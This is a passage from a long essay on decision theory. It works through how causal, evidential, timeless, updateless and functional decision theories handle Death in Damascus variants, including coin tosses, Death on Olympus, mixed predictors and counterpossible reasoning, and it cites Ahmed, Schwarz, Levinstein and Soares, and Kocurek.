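| Counts all worlds at their original probabilities (UDT) | $990,000 | $980,110 |

LessWrong describes a timeless agent as considering different outputs but only in the current branch, which fits going to Aleppo better. Yudkowsky's manuscript can't settle the question because it doesn't contain the final algorithm. The traveller doesn't reliably stay in Damascus on either reading of TDT, so TDT and UDT differ here. The published equation for FDT agrees with UDT in this case, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent should allow for the possibility that she would have observed something different if she had acted differently.

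The possibility of wavering also limits the earlier result about stability, which assumed that Death's location depends on the traveller's decision. In Arbital's version, the accidents happen independently of the traveller, but Death's decision to speak depends on what the traveller would do.

### Reading the appointment book

Suppose the traveller can read in Death's appointment book which city is listed for him. A policy must then specify what he does for each of the two possible entries, so he has four policies to choose from.

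| Policy | If he reads "Damascus" | If he reads "Aleppo" | Entry that would come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | Stays | Flees never | "Damascus" |
| Always flee | Flees | Flees | "Aleppo" |
| Obey the book | Stays | Flees | Either |
| Defy the book | Flees | Stays | Neither |

Death can write a correct entry for anyone who follows one of the first three policies in the table. But if the traveller's policy is to defy the book, whatever Death writes will be wrong, even if Death knows exactly how the traveller would respond to each entry. Assuming that the book is only 99% accurate doesn't solve this, because a traveller who always defies the book makes every entry he reads wrong.

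Stating only that "the book is always right" therefore leaves out what happens to a traveller who defies the book, and the updateless answer depends on that. This section considers three ways of completing the problem.

Death might leave the page blank when no entry would come true, and kill the traveller wherever he goes. Defying the book then can't save him. If the page is blank, he does best to stay in Damascus, which gives him $0, the same as if he always stayed.

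Death might instead leave the page blank and spare the traveller, as under Rule L. A policy of defying the book is then worth $1,000,000, though the traveller never acts on it because he never reads the name of a city.

Finally, Death might always write an entry, choosing "Damascus" if the traveller would stay after reading "Damascus" and "Aleppo" otherwise. The traveller who defies the book would flee after reading "Damascus", so Death writes "Aleppo". The traveller then stays in Damascus and lives, for a payoff of $1,000,000. The entry is wrong even though Death correctly predicted how the traveller would respond to "Damascus".

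The same precaution appears in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Gary Drescher. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave the other $1,000 behind *on seeing both boxes full*. This rule determines what she does for every policy. Someone who would take both full boxes will probably find one of them empty. With a 99% accurate predictor, a policy of leaving the $1,000 behind when both boxes are full is worth about $990,000, and a policy of taking it is worth about $11,000. Fiona therefore leaves the $1,000 behind, even when she can see the million.

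A causal traveller who has read the name of a city in the book knows where Death is, so he no longer has to infer it from his own plans. He goes to the other city without wavering. This amounts to a policy of defying the book, and if Death uses the fixed test, he does as well as the updateless traveller. But if Death leaves the page blank for people who would defy the book and comes for them anyway, the causal traveller is back in the original problem and wavers again.

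A timeless traveller who updates on the page has a different difficulty, which is that the value of fleeing can be undefined. Suppose Death uses the fixed test and the traveller reads "Damascus". If his computation returned "flee" on reading "Damascus", Death would have written "Aleppo", so there is no world in which he reads "Damascus" and then flees. When he evaluates fleeing, he counts only worlds that match what he has read, so he has none to count. The updateless traveller can assign fleeing a value because he also counts the worlds in which he reads something else.

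## What if the traveller can toss a coin that Death cannot foresee?

If Death can foresee whatever the traveller decides, the most the traveller can save is the $1,000 the journey would cost. He could do much better if Death couldn't foresee everything he does. In "Dicing with Death" (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed adds a merchant who, for a small fee, will toss a fair coin to settle where the traveller goes. The traveller goes to Aleppo on heads and stays in Damascus on tails. Death can foresee whether he will pay for the toss, but not how the coin will land, because the coin is indeterministic.

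Buying the toss raises the traveller's chance of survival from almost zero to one half. Ahmed argues that buying is plainly the rational choice, that CDT never recommends it, and that CDT is therefore false.

### Why a causal traveller never pays

Let *p* again be the traveller's credence that Death is in Damascus. A free toss would give him an even chance of staying and of fleeing, so its causal expected utility is the average of the two:

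U(free toss) = ½ × (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + ½ × (p × 1,000,000 − 1,000) = 499,500

The credence *p* cancels out when the values of the two cities are averaged, so a free toss is worth $499,500 whatever *p* is. The better city is always worth at least that much, and the traveller can go there without paying the merchant. If the merchant charges a fee *f*, the toss is worth 499,500 − *f*, which is less than the better city is worth. When *p* is 0.9, for example, fleeing looks worth $899,000. At the balance point of 0.5005, each city is worth as much as a free toss, so a fee of one cent is enough to make him refuse.

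*On Dicing with Death* (Lu 2018) defends CDT against Ahmed but accepts this part of his argument. That part follows from a general result in *Why Be Random?* (Icard 2019). If the probabilities of the states are the same whatever the agent does, the value of a random mixture of acts is a weighted average of the acts' values, so no mixture is better than the best act in it.

A free toss would not reliably help a causal traveller either. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, a causal agent never strictly prefers to toss a coin, so he could break every tie by choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. That rule would send the traveller to Aleppo, where Death would be waiting.

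### What the toss is worth to the other theories

A timeless traveller sets the node for his decision to "buy the toss". Death foresees the purchase, but wherever Death waits, the coin sends the traveller to that city half the time. The toss is therefore worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 before the fee. If Death predicts perfectly, staying is worth $0, so the traveller will pay any fee below $499,500. If Death foresees decisions made without the coin only 99% of the time, staying is worth $10,000, and the traveller will pay only a fee below $489,500.

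An updateless traveller gets the same figures by comparing policies, provided Death would have warned him under every policy. An evidential traveller also buys, because buying is good evidence of a better chance of survival.

The averaging proof fails for these travellers because *p* depends on what they choose. *p* is 1 if they stay and 0 if they flee, so staying is worth $0 and fleeing is worth −$1,000, an average of −$500. The toss is worth half a million dollars more than that average because it is the only option that hides the traveller's destination.

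In Ahmed's story the coin decides where the traveller goes. Suppose instead that he could see it land heads, which tells him to leave, and still stay at home. A causal traveller who thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city values staying at $500,000 and obeying the coin at $499,000, so he stays. But Death can easily foresee the choice of a man who stays on both heads and tails. Once the traveller realises he is this predictable, he faces the original problem again. A timeless traveller obeys the coin, because if his decision function returned "stay" on heads, Death would have known to wait in Damascus.

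*Cheating Death in Damascus* contains a version called Random Coin, in which life is worth $1,000, the journey is free and the coin costs $1. A causal agent values the toss at $499 and the better city at $500 or more, so it refuses the coin. Levinstein and Soares doubt that even committed causal decision theorists would refuse it if they really faced this choice. They allow that some other version of CDT might recommend buying the coin.

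### Does the traveller already have a coin?

One reply from causal decision theorists is that the traveller can get for free what the merchant is selling. William Harper, who helped devise the original problem, wrote in 1986 that an agent who reaches the balance point has reasoned himself into "becoming a chance device". If Death can't foresee what such an agent will choose, an undecided traveller already has an even chance of living, and CDT is right to refuse the fee. Lu takes this view and sees no reason why an agent couldn't have such an internal chance device.

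Harper explicitly assumes that Death can foresee the probabilities but not the result of the toss. Ahmed assumes that Death can foresee how the traveller's indecision will end. Levinstein and Soares assume this too, and call the traveller's mental coin "pseudo-random" because he can find no pattern in it, but Death knows how it will land.

Lu doubts that anyone could coherently believe in a Death who foresees the traveller's arbitrary pick but not the merchant's coin. Death might extrapolate from the traveller's past behaviour, but the traveller has never been in this situation. Death might instead simulate his reasoning, but Lu replies that the simulation would only reach the balance point, where the traveller has no reason to choose one city over the other.

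The argument about simulation is weak. A pick can seem random to the person who makes it and still follow from the state of their brain. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of an agent that is a deterministic computer program. A predictor with its source code can simulate it completely, including how it breaks ties, but the code doesn't determine how somebody else's coin will land.

People are also somewhat predictable when they try not to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and had won 61% more often than it lost. Even modest foresight like this would make the coin valuable. If Death foresaw 60% of the traveller's arbitrary picks, and the traveller picked each city half the time, picking would be worth about $399,500, and the merchant's toss would be worth $100,000 more.

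### Two penalty kicks

Lu also argues that the intuition in favour of buying belongs to a different case. Suppose you are taking a penalty against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties by reading the kicker's face and muscles during the run-up. A gadget can randomise the direction of your kick at the last moment, but it leaves a small scar. You should use it, even according to CDT, because it deprives the goalkeeper of the information he needs.

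Now suppose the goalkeeper decides which way to dive when you step onto the pitch, and then shuts his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would then give you a scar and no advantage, and that Death, who made his prediction long ago, is like this second goalkeeper.

I doubt most readers will share this intuition if the second goalkeeper really saves 99% of penalties with his eyes shut. Players who choose a side themselves score about 1% of the time, and players who use the gadget score about half the time. Someone who already holds the dive fixed while comparing the options will agree with Lu, but the example gives nobody else a reason to. Lu concedes that the causal verdict is highly counterintuitive and that causal agents will fare badly, but blames the bizarre situation.

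### Schwarz's four cases

Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Dicing with death*, which takes its title from Ahmed's paper, separates the cases by what Death can foresee. The table applies his comparison to the traveller's payoffs, assuming the causal traveller ends up undecided at the balance point. A timeless traveller with the same options would do as well as the evidential one.

| What Death can foresee | Causal traveller | Evidential traveller |
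|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the undecided traveller's pick | About $499,500 | $499,500 minus the fee |
| The coin but not the pick | About $499,500 | $0 |
| The pick but not the coin | About −$500 | $499,500 minus the fee |
| Both | About −$500 | $0 |

CDT does better when Death can't foresee the pick, so Schwarz counts those cases against EDT. But the evidential traveller does worse there only because the table doesn't include picking arbitrarily as an option. If it did, he would also take the chance of survival, since he would lose nothing by it.

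In Ahmed's case, Death foresees the traveller's pick but not the coin. Schwarz denies that CDT recommends indecision here, because an undecided traveller can be sure he will die, just as he could when there was no merchant. Buying the toss isn't stable either. A traveller who is sure he will buy it thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so he would rather stay in Damascus and keep the fee. So no decision or state of indecision passes the causal test.

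To make this seem less strange, Schwarz imagines that the traveller must give up his arms to toss the coin. Someone who expects to do so may think that he could instead go straight to Aleppo, keep his arms and have a fair chance of living. A timeless traveller would answer that Death foresees people who act on that thought. If the fee were $400,000, he would pay it, because he would be left with $99,500 on average instead of the $0 he would get by staying.

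Schwarz notes, however, that deciding to buy the toss ranks first if one orders these unstable states by how well the agent can expect to do in each.

A backup rule based on this ranking would bring CDT close to timeless decision theory. To rank the states, one has to suppose that Death has foreseen each decision. Staying is then worth $0, fleeing −$1,000 and the toss $499,500 minus the fee, which are the values that theory assigns. Without the merchant, the same ranking would favour staying in Damascus. A causal decision theorist who adopted the rule would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that decision is stable and the rule would never apply.

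### When Death knows only the probabilities

Suppose now that the traveller can choose the odds of his own coin. Death knows the odds but not the result, and he picks a city by a separate draw with the same odds. If the traveller stays with probability *s*, Death is in Damascus with probability *s*, and the two draws are independent. The traveller lives if they end up in different cities, so his expected payoff is

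V(s) = 2s(1 − s) × 1,000,000 − (1 − s) × 1,000

The first term is his chance of living multiplied by the value of his life, and the second is the expected cost of the journey. The best value of *s* is where the slope of this function is zero:

dV/ds = 2,001,000 − 4,000,000s = 0

which gives s = 0.50025. This is the timeless answer, because it takes into account that a different *s* would have meant different odds for Death.

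The causal calculation holds Death's probability fixed at *d* while the traveller's probability, *s*, varies. The slope is then 1,001,000 − 2,000,000*d*, which is zero only when *d* is 0.5005. The traveller then requires *s* to equal *d*, which gives the balance point of 0.5005. The causal calculation therefore sets the two probabilities equal after looking for the best *s*, whereas the other calculation does so before.

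The difference comes from how Death's odds affect the traveller. At *s* = 0.5005, a small change in the traveller's odds would not affect his expected payoff if Death's odds stayed the same. But the traveller is in Damascus slightly more often than not, so he gains if Death is there less often. When Death's odds follow his, he should therefore lower *s* a little. At *s* = 0.50025 the two effects cancel. Raising *s* would gain him $500 per unit of probability through his own movements and lose him the same amount through Death's.

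With these payoffs, the causal traveller's mistake costs only 12.5 cents on average. The timeless odds are worth about $499,500.13, while the causal odds and a fair coin are each worth $499,500. But the gap grows with the square of the travel cost. If the journey cost $400,000, the timeless traveller would stay with probability 0.6 and get $320,000 on average, while the causal traveller would stay with probability 0.7 and get $300,000.

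If the causal traveller set his odds on a dial and Death read the dial before drawing a city, his choice would cause Death's odds, so he would choose the same odds as the timeless traveller. Icard makes a similar point about a rock-paper-scissors opponent who learns your probabilities before she moves. The dispute is over whether the traveller should reason the same way when Death foresaw the setting instead of reading it.

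### Armstrong's mistake and his correction

Stuart Armstrong compared the two answers on LessWrong in 2017. In *Statistical Death in Damascus*, a post he has since marked as an error, he gave 0.50025 as the causal balance point and concluded that causal and functional agents agree about a Death who knows only the odds. He had set the two probabilities equal too early. *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* corrects this and gives 0.5005 for the causal agent and 0.50025 for the functional one. His payoffs of $1,000 for survival and $1 for the journey have the same ratio as the traveller's, so these probabilities also apply to the traveller.

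The corrected post also argues that Joyce's version of CDT fails under a change that should make no causal difference. The agent names a number *x* between 0 and 1 instead of choosing a city. A random process then produces another number between 0 and 1, and he flees if it is below *x*. Death foresees both numbers. Armstrong says the agent should now see that Death will find him whatever *x* is. With the traveller's payoffs, naming *x* therefore costs him $1,000 × *x* on average, so he should name zero, which means staying in Damascus.

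This conclusion follows only if the agent lets Death's location vary with each *x* he considers. A strict causal decision theorist would hold Death's location fixed because it is already settled, just as she does when the options are cities. Armstrong anticipates the objection that his method is no longer causal, and replies that Joyce's theory has already given up strict causal reasoning by letting the agent's expectations about his own act change his beliefs about Death. But revising one's beliefs about where Death is differs from supposing that Death would have been somewhere else. Joyce accepts only the first, so the argument doesn't force him to accept Armstrong's conclusion.

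### Death on Olympus

In Levinstein and Soares's Death on Olympus, the traveller has no coin but has a third place to go, Mount Olympus. Going to Aleppo is free, and escaping Death is worth $1,000. Climbing Olympus costs $1,001, but anyone who dies there gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
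| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Each city is better than Olympus wherever Death is, so the climb is causally dominated. Carl, the causal agent, therefore goes to one of the cities, where he dies and gets $0. Fiona, the functional agent, compares the outcomes of meeting Death in each place, climbs the mountain and gets $500. If Death is equally accurate about all three places, climbing is the better choice whenever he is right more than about 67% of the time.

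A causal theory with a different account of how deliberation ends might handle Random Coin correctly. That change wouldn't help in Olympus, because any theory that rejects dominated acts must reject the climb. The only exception Levinstein and Soares know of is Wolfgang Spohn's unusual version of CDT, which also takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

A causal decision theorist who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because dominance favours it may also be willing to stay off the mountain. But dominance leaves her with an act she can settle on there, whereas here it rules out the climb and leaves her wavering between two cities, and she expects to die in either one.

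### Cases without an appointment

EDT also recommends buying the coin and climbing Olympus, so Levinstein and Soares need another case to distinguish it from FDT. In XOR Blackmail, a woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if there are no termites and she would pay on receiving the letter, or if there are termites and she would refuse. Otherwise, the predictor sends no letter.

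When the letter arrives, an evidential agent pays, because paying is evidence that the house is sound. A functional agent refuses, because her decision affects whether she gets the letter but not whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is 1%, a policy of paying costs $10,990 on average and a policy of refusing costs $10,000. (Levinstein and Soares's own formula also charges the payer $1,000 when there are termites, although she would get no letter then. The verdict is the same.)

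Levinstein and Soares also discuss the button that kills all psychopaths. A causal agent who deliberates gradually may still press it with a small probability, but Fiona never does. On the reading they prefer, being a psychopath consists partly in how one would decide in cases like this, so if Fiona's decision function returned "press", she would be a psychopath. This extends subjunctive dependence from predictions to facts about the agent's character. The verdict depends on that reading, and they acknowledge that one could instead treat psychopathy as a condition that bypasses her reasoning.

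Their last case, Murder Lesion, comes from Joyce and works in that second way. Shooting a tyrant is worth 10 if the shot hits and −30 if it misses, and holding fire is worth 0. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot and always miss, while 10% of the rest shoot and always hit. A causal agent's deliberation reaches equilibrium when her credence that she has the lesion is 0.25. With Joyce's figures, she then shoots with a probability of about 32%. Levinstein and Soares say the probability is 25% however strong the correlation is, but this holds only when the correlation is nearly perfect.

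They argue that a fixed function returns the same output whether or not a person has a lesion, so the lesion must change how often the person follows the function. In their version, people act automatically with probability *y* and otherwise follow FDT's advice. Advising them to shoot then adds (1 − y) × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30) = 2 − 2y, so FDT recommends shooting.

Yet with Joyce's figures, two thirds of shooters have the lesion, and shooters' average payoff is about −16.7. Levinstein and Soares accept that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, and attribute this to factors that FDT can't control. Their case for buying the coin therefore needs both the fact that buyers live longer and the claim that Death's prediction, unlike the lesion, depends on what the traveller's decision function returns.

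## Does stability depend on how Death makes the prediction?

The timeless traveller keeps to his answer because he takes Death's location to depend on what his decision function returns. This makes sense if Death predicts by working out what the traveller will decide. But Death might instead check for a small mark that people who are going to flee are born with on their backs. The mark could be as reliable as a perfect simulation without containing any model of how the traveller reasons.

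An evidential traveller stays in Damascus whichever method Death uses. A timeless traveller treats the two methods differently and can start to waver like a causal traveller if Death relies on the mark.

### Lesions and predictors

Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion to distinguish subjunctive dependence, which requires two systems to compute or model the same function, from mere correlation. In their version, smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. The lesion causes a love of smoking, and 99% of people who have it get cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, EDT values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000. EDT gives the same two values for one-boxing and two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because an evidential agent can use the same table of probabilities for both problems, with different labels.

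Gibbard and Harper concluded that a consistent agent must either take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem, or take one box and refrain from smoking. An agent who follows functional decision theory takes one box and smokes, because the predictor models her decision function and the lesion doesn't. Her causal diagram therefore has an arrow from the function to the prediction but none from the function to the cancer.

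The diagram must be drawn carefully because the lesion affects what the agent, Fiona, wants. Yudkowsky and Soares give her two possible sets of preferences, one that includes a love of smoking and one that doesn't. Each set has its own decision function, and the lesion determines which function controls her actions. She can't tell by introspection which one she is running. Setting the smoke-lover's function to "smoke" doesn't change her probability *p* of having the lesion, so smoking comes out better by *p* × $1,000, the value of smoking multiplied by the chance that this function is in control.

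Yudkowsky has a simpler way to tell the cases apart, which is to ask whether a causal agent would bind himself in advance. He would bind himself to take one box before the predictor examines him, because the promise would change what the predictor finds. He would not bind himself to avoid chewing gum in the case of the abscess gene, because no promise can change his genes. The same test applies to Death. An early and binding promise to stay in Damascus would have changed the entry in Death's book if he works out what people will decide, but not if he looks at a birthmark.

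Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, show how little the formulas differ. They divide the facts into those downstream of the agent's choice, *C*, and all the others, *K*, which they call upstream. EDT then values an act *a* at

Σ_K P(K | a) Σ_C P(C | K, a) × u(K, C, a)

while CDT and FDT both value it at

Σ_K P(K) Σ_C P(C | K, a) × u(K, C, a)

EDT lets the act change the probabilities of upstream facts, but CDT and FDT don't. CDT and FDT differ only in which facts they count as upstream. CDT counts a fact as downstream if the physical act influences it, while FDT counts it as downstream if the output of the agent's decision procedure influences it, causally or not. Death's entry is upstream of the ride to Aleppo, but it is downstream of the traveller's decision procedure if Death worked out what the traveller would decide. The birthmark is upstream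 of both the ride and the decision procedure.

Isaacs and Levinstein add that a predictor doesn't have to run the agent's procedure, as long as the procedure's output influences the prediction. Suppose the traveller thought the problem through last night, decided to flee, and packed a bag. Death saw the bag and wrote "Aleppo" without simulating anything. The traveller packed because of an earlier run of the same reasoning, and would not have packed if that reasoning had led to "stay". A prediction based on a visible sign can therefore depend subjunctively on the traveller's reasoning if the traveller's own deliberation produced the sign.

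### A Death who uses both methods

Suppose that with probability *r* Death works out what the traveller's decision function returns, and otherwise looks for the mark on the traveller's back. The traveller doesn't know which method Death used and has never seen his own back. He believes that everyone who flees has the mark and nobody who stays does, so he is certain that Death will find him.

Let *q* be his credence that he will stay, which is also his credence that he has no mark. When he considers staying, he sets the output of his function to "stay" and leaves the mark as it is. He would live only if Death looked at his back and saw a mark, which has a probability of (1 − r)(1 − q). When he considers fleeing, he would live only if Death looked at his back and saw nothing. The two values are

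V(stay) = (1 − r)(1 − q) × 1,000,000

V(flee) = (1 − r)q × 1,000,000 − 1,000

If he expects to stay, *q* is 1, so staying is worth $0 and fleeing is worth (1 − r) × $1,000,000 − $1,000. Staying is then better if *r* is above 0.999, and the two options tie if *r* is exactly 0.999. If he expects to flee, *q* is 0 and staying always looks better. He therefore has no ratifiable option if *r* is below 0.999.

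| Chance that Death works out the decision | Expecting to stay: value of staying, fleeing | Expecting to flee: value of staying, fleeing | Credence in staying at which the cities tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0, $999,000 | $1,000,000, −$1,000 | 0.5005 |
| 0.9 | $0, $99,000 | $100,000, −$1,000 | 0.505 |
| 0.99 | $0, $9,000 | $10,000, −$1,000 | 0.55 |
| 0.999 | $0, $0 | $1,000, −$1,000 | 1 |

The top row shows the causal traveller's predicament. As *r* rises, the balance point, q = 0.5 + 0.0005 ÷ (1 − r), moves towards certainty of staying. Staying is stable only when *r* is at least 0.999, because the journey costs just a thousandth of what a life is worth. If the journey cost $100,000, the threshold would be 0.9.

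A timeless traveller may buy the survival ticket, which costs $1 and pays $11 if he lives. If *r* is 0.5, at the balance point he thinks he has about a 25% chance of living in either city, so he expects to gain about $1.75 from the ticket. But the ticket never pays, because Death always finds him. He makes this mistake whenever *r* is below about 0.82.

The evidential traveller, by contrast, treats going to a city as proof that Death is there, so he values staying at $0 and fleeing at −$1,000 whatever *r* and *q* are.

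His steadiness is a disadvantage in other cases. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a prisoner, John, whose captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds they show him a light, which has a 90% chance of being red after tails and a 10% chance after heads. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin. His captors then erase his memory of the round, and he is sure that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

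If John refuses to pay, a red light leaves him 90% sure that he will be tortured. If he pays, he might have rigged the red light himself, so his credence falls to between 50% and 90%. Under EDT, he should therefore pay, although paying doesn't affect the coin. Under CDT and FDT, he should keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that their reasoning relies on a disputed view of how people should update when they don't know which round they are in.

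### Would the traveller believe in the mark?

The traveller wavers because he thinks the mark matches his choice exactly, but he has a reason to doubt this if he knows his own motives. A birthmark can't directly cause anyone to go to Aleppo, so it is presumably connected with fleeing through the mind, perhaps through a nervous temperament. If he can feel how nervous he is, he already has the evidence about the mark that his choice would have given him.

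This is the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells used on behalf of EDT. In Yudkowsky's case of the abscess gene, someone who notices a craving for the protective gum learns that she probably has the gene. Her choice to chew or not then gives her no further evidence about the gene, so she might as well chew it for the protection. If she can't detect the craving, Eells has her treat each tentative decision as evidence and reconsider. Yudkowsky points out that this process might never end.

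Suppose the traveller has examined his feelings and *s* is his credence that he has no mark. His expectations about his choice no longer affect *s*, so he can reach a stable answer by putting *s* in place of *q* in the two formulas. If *r* is 0.9 and he feels so calm that he is sure he has no mark, staying is worth $0 and fleeing is worth $99,000. He flees, and knowing that he will flee doesn't change his mind. If he is instead sure that he has the mark, staying is worth $100,000 and he stays. Either way he has a real 10% chance of living, because he does the opposite of what the mark indicates.

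Yudkowsky also asks how the correlation in the gum case could exist. If everyone who had read the research chewed gum, chewing would not be evidence about a person's genes. To keep the correlation, he imagines that people without the gene are instinctive evidential reasoners who avoid gum, while those with the gene decide in a different way that leads them to chew.

Louie, who isn't sure whether he has the gene, considers what would happen if the carriers' computation returned "don't chew". Everyone who ran it would then avoid gum. Avoiding gum would no longer be a sign of good genes, and more carriers would get abscesses, so Louie has no reason left to abstain.

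A similar argument applies to the birthmark. Timeless travellers with the same beliefs and payoffs run the same computation, so they all make the same choice. If some of them have the mark and others don't, the mark can't match all their choices. Yudkowsky and Soares object to the smoking lesion problem in the same way. In a population of evidential agents, nobody would smoke, so smoking couldn't be correlated with the lesion. The problem therefore requires the agent to have false beliefs about people like herself. They call it "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

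These replies make the mixed example less likely to arise, but they don't rule it out. People often can't tell why they choose as they do, and a mark might correlate with differences in reasoning that introspection doesn't reveal. A traveller who has seen Death predict correctly a thousand times by looking at people's backs has good evidence that the mark matches their choices, and little reason to think he is an exception.

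### Finding the arrows

The traveller needs to know whether his diagram should include an arrow from his decision function to whatever Death looked at. Judea Pearl developed methods for inferring causal arrows from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no such method exists for other kinds of subjunctive dependence, and they call this "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory. They wanted an operator that takes any logical statement and returns the probabilities that would hold if it were true, but they couldn't define one, so FDT requires the agent to start with a finished diagram.

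Yudkowsky's two calculators suggest a partial test of whether a diagram of the problem needs an arrow between the traveller's decision and Death's prediction. Someone who has inspected every part of both calculators can still learn from one display what the other will show. Suppose the traveller likewise knows everything about what Death looked at but hasn't worked out its consequences. If Death looked at his back, the traveller already knows whether the mark is there, so his choice tells him nothing more about where Death will be. If Death built a model of his mind, the traveller could inspect every part of the model and still learn from his own decision what it will return, so only this case needs the arrow. The test is less helpful when Death's model is rough.

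Even with the right diagram, the traveller has to suppose that his function returned something it doesn't return. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post that draws on his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz doubts that anyone has a good model of how to suppose the impossible. Mathematicians suppose impossible things in proofs by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. If the traveller reasoned like this, supposing that his function returned "flee" would imply both that Death is in Aleppo and that Death is in Damascus.

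The philosopher William MacAskill raises a related worry in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Because the laws of nature rest on mathematics, he imagines the closest world in which a mathematical truth fails as one without atoms or electrons, and such a world would not contain Death either.

Schwarz also asks whether the traveller's probabilities would still obey the laws of probability. While the traveller supposes that his function returned "flee", he presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the function returns "stay". He would then be certain of arithmetic and also certain that something it entails is false, which the laws forbid.

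Schwarz also asks whether a different FDT recommendation in this problem would mean different recommendations in others. If so, an agent might choose an act here because of the benefits of some other act elsewhere. Supposing a different recommendation also means supposing that everyone else who follows FDT would have acted on it. In Schwarz's example Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father followed FDT when facing the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, the man probably wouldn't exist. He prefers a miserable existence to none, so FDT recommends that he have children.

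One reader replied that a family of such reasoners is impossible, because the first would have had no reason to have children. Schwarz answered that the father need only have been likely to choose the same way. A timeless agent who counts only worlds that fit what he has observed could avoid the problem, since he exists in all of them. An updateless agent can't give that reply.

### Kocurek's way around the impossible

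Schwarz questions whether the supposition has to be impossible. An agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in this problem, which is an ordinary contingent claim. Kocurek develops this idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*.

Suppose a lottery draws the number 7. The winning number could have been even, but 7 could not have been, although 7 is the winning number. The phrase "my decision function" is ambiguous in the same way. If it names the particular function that the traveller runs, that function could not have returned anything else. If it means whichever function he runs, it could have returned "flee", because he could have run a different one.

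Kocurek argues that this looser reading still gives the verdicts functional decision theorists want, which are to take one box, smoke, and stay in Damascus. If the traveller had been someone whose function returns "flee", Death would have examined that person yesterday and written "Aleppo". Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different function, because they say the predictor examined the old one. Their objection has force if the agent imagines swapping functions at the moment of choice, but much less if she imagines having run the other function all along.

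The impossible reading matters only to an agent who is certain which function she runs, and who stays certain even while supposing that the function returned something else. Kocurek thinks few people are this certain, though years of therapy or a series of brain scans might make someone so. A decision theorist might also be so convinced of a theory that she is sure she would follow it whatever it recommended. Artificial agents that can read their own source code are a more serious exception, because FDT's developers had such agents in mind from the start.

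For these agents, Kocurek suggests treating an impossible supposition as a change in what words mean, so the agent doesn't have to imagine a world where mathematics is false. To suppose that a function returned "flee", she considers other interpretations of her own terms, picks those that make "this function returns 'flee'" true, and checks what else they make true.

This also answers Schwarz's question about probability. A theorist states the laws of probability using "not" and "and" in their ordinary senses, and the laws hold for sentences in that language. An agent who supposes something impossible may be using the same words in altered senses. Within the supposition, the agent can be certain of a sentence of the form "A and not A" in the altered senses, while the theorist's sentence of that form still has a probability of zero.

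Kocurek, who favours CDT, doesn't regard this as a complete theory. Very many reinterpretations are possible, and which are reasonable depends on the context. The traveller would have to decide whether to reinterpret only the words describing his own function or also those describing Death's model of it, and only the second gives the timeless answer. This is another form of the question of where the arrows in the diagram go. Kocurek suggests that artificial agents might learn by trial and error which diagrams bring the best results in typical problems, but says an account of how to judge such claims would be more satisfying.

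### Predictors who know very little

Several objections in MacAskill's *Critique* are about whether FDT is well defined. One is that most ways of predicting people don't involve modelling their reasoning. Suppose that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take both. A predictor who knows only the player's nationality can do better than chance, which is enough to create the problem. The connection would be a mere correlation under FDT, so the theory would recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this would happen in the great majority of Newcomb cases.

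Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that defenders of the theory could accept that its advice depends on how the predictor works. MacAskill replies that the theory then loses much of its appeal, because the intuition in favour of taking one box never seemed to depend on that.

That is a fair point about the intuition, but someone who knows that the predictor looked only at her passport may well feel differently about the boxes from someone who knows that it simulated her. MacAskill's examples also differ from one another, and one of them is a predictor who knows how the player has acted before. If she faced similar choices and reasoned about them the same way, her record reflects what her decision function returns, much as the packed bag does.

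MacAskill next objects that FDT's advice changes too abruptly. If a physical process, like the lesion, both inclines people to take one box and puts money in the opaque box, FDT recommends taking both. But if that process changes little by little into a full predictor with a model of the player, the recommendation must switch at some point to taking one box. MacAskill finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference.

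The switch is harmless if the player is merely unsure what kind of process she faces. Yudkowsky represents such doubt with an extra variable in the diagram that selects which computation the predictor runs. If *g* is her probability that the prediction depends perfectly on her decision function, and the box's contents are otherwise unrelated to that function, taking one box raises her expected winnings by *g* × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000. She therefore switches to one box when *g* passes 0.001. The two acts are equally good at that point, so she loses almost nothing by being slightly wrong about *g*. EDT also has a switching point, at a predictor accuracy of 50.05%. In the mixed Damascus example, the balance point likewise moves smoothly to certainty as *r* approaches 0.999.

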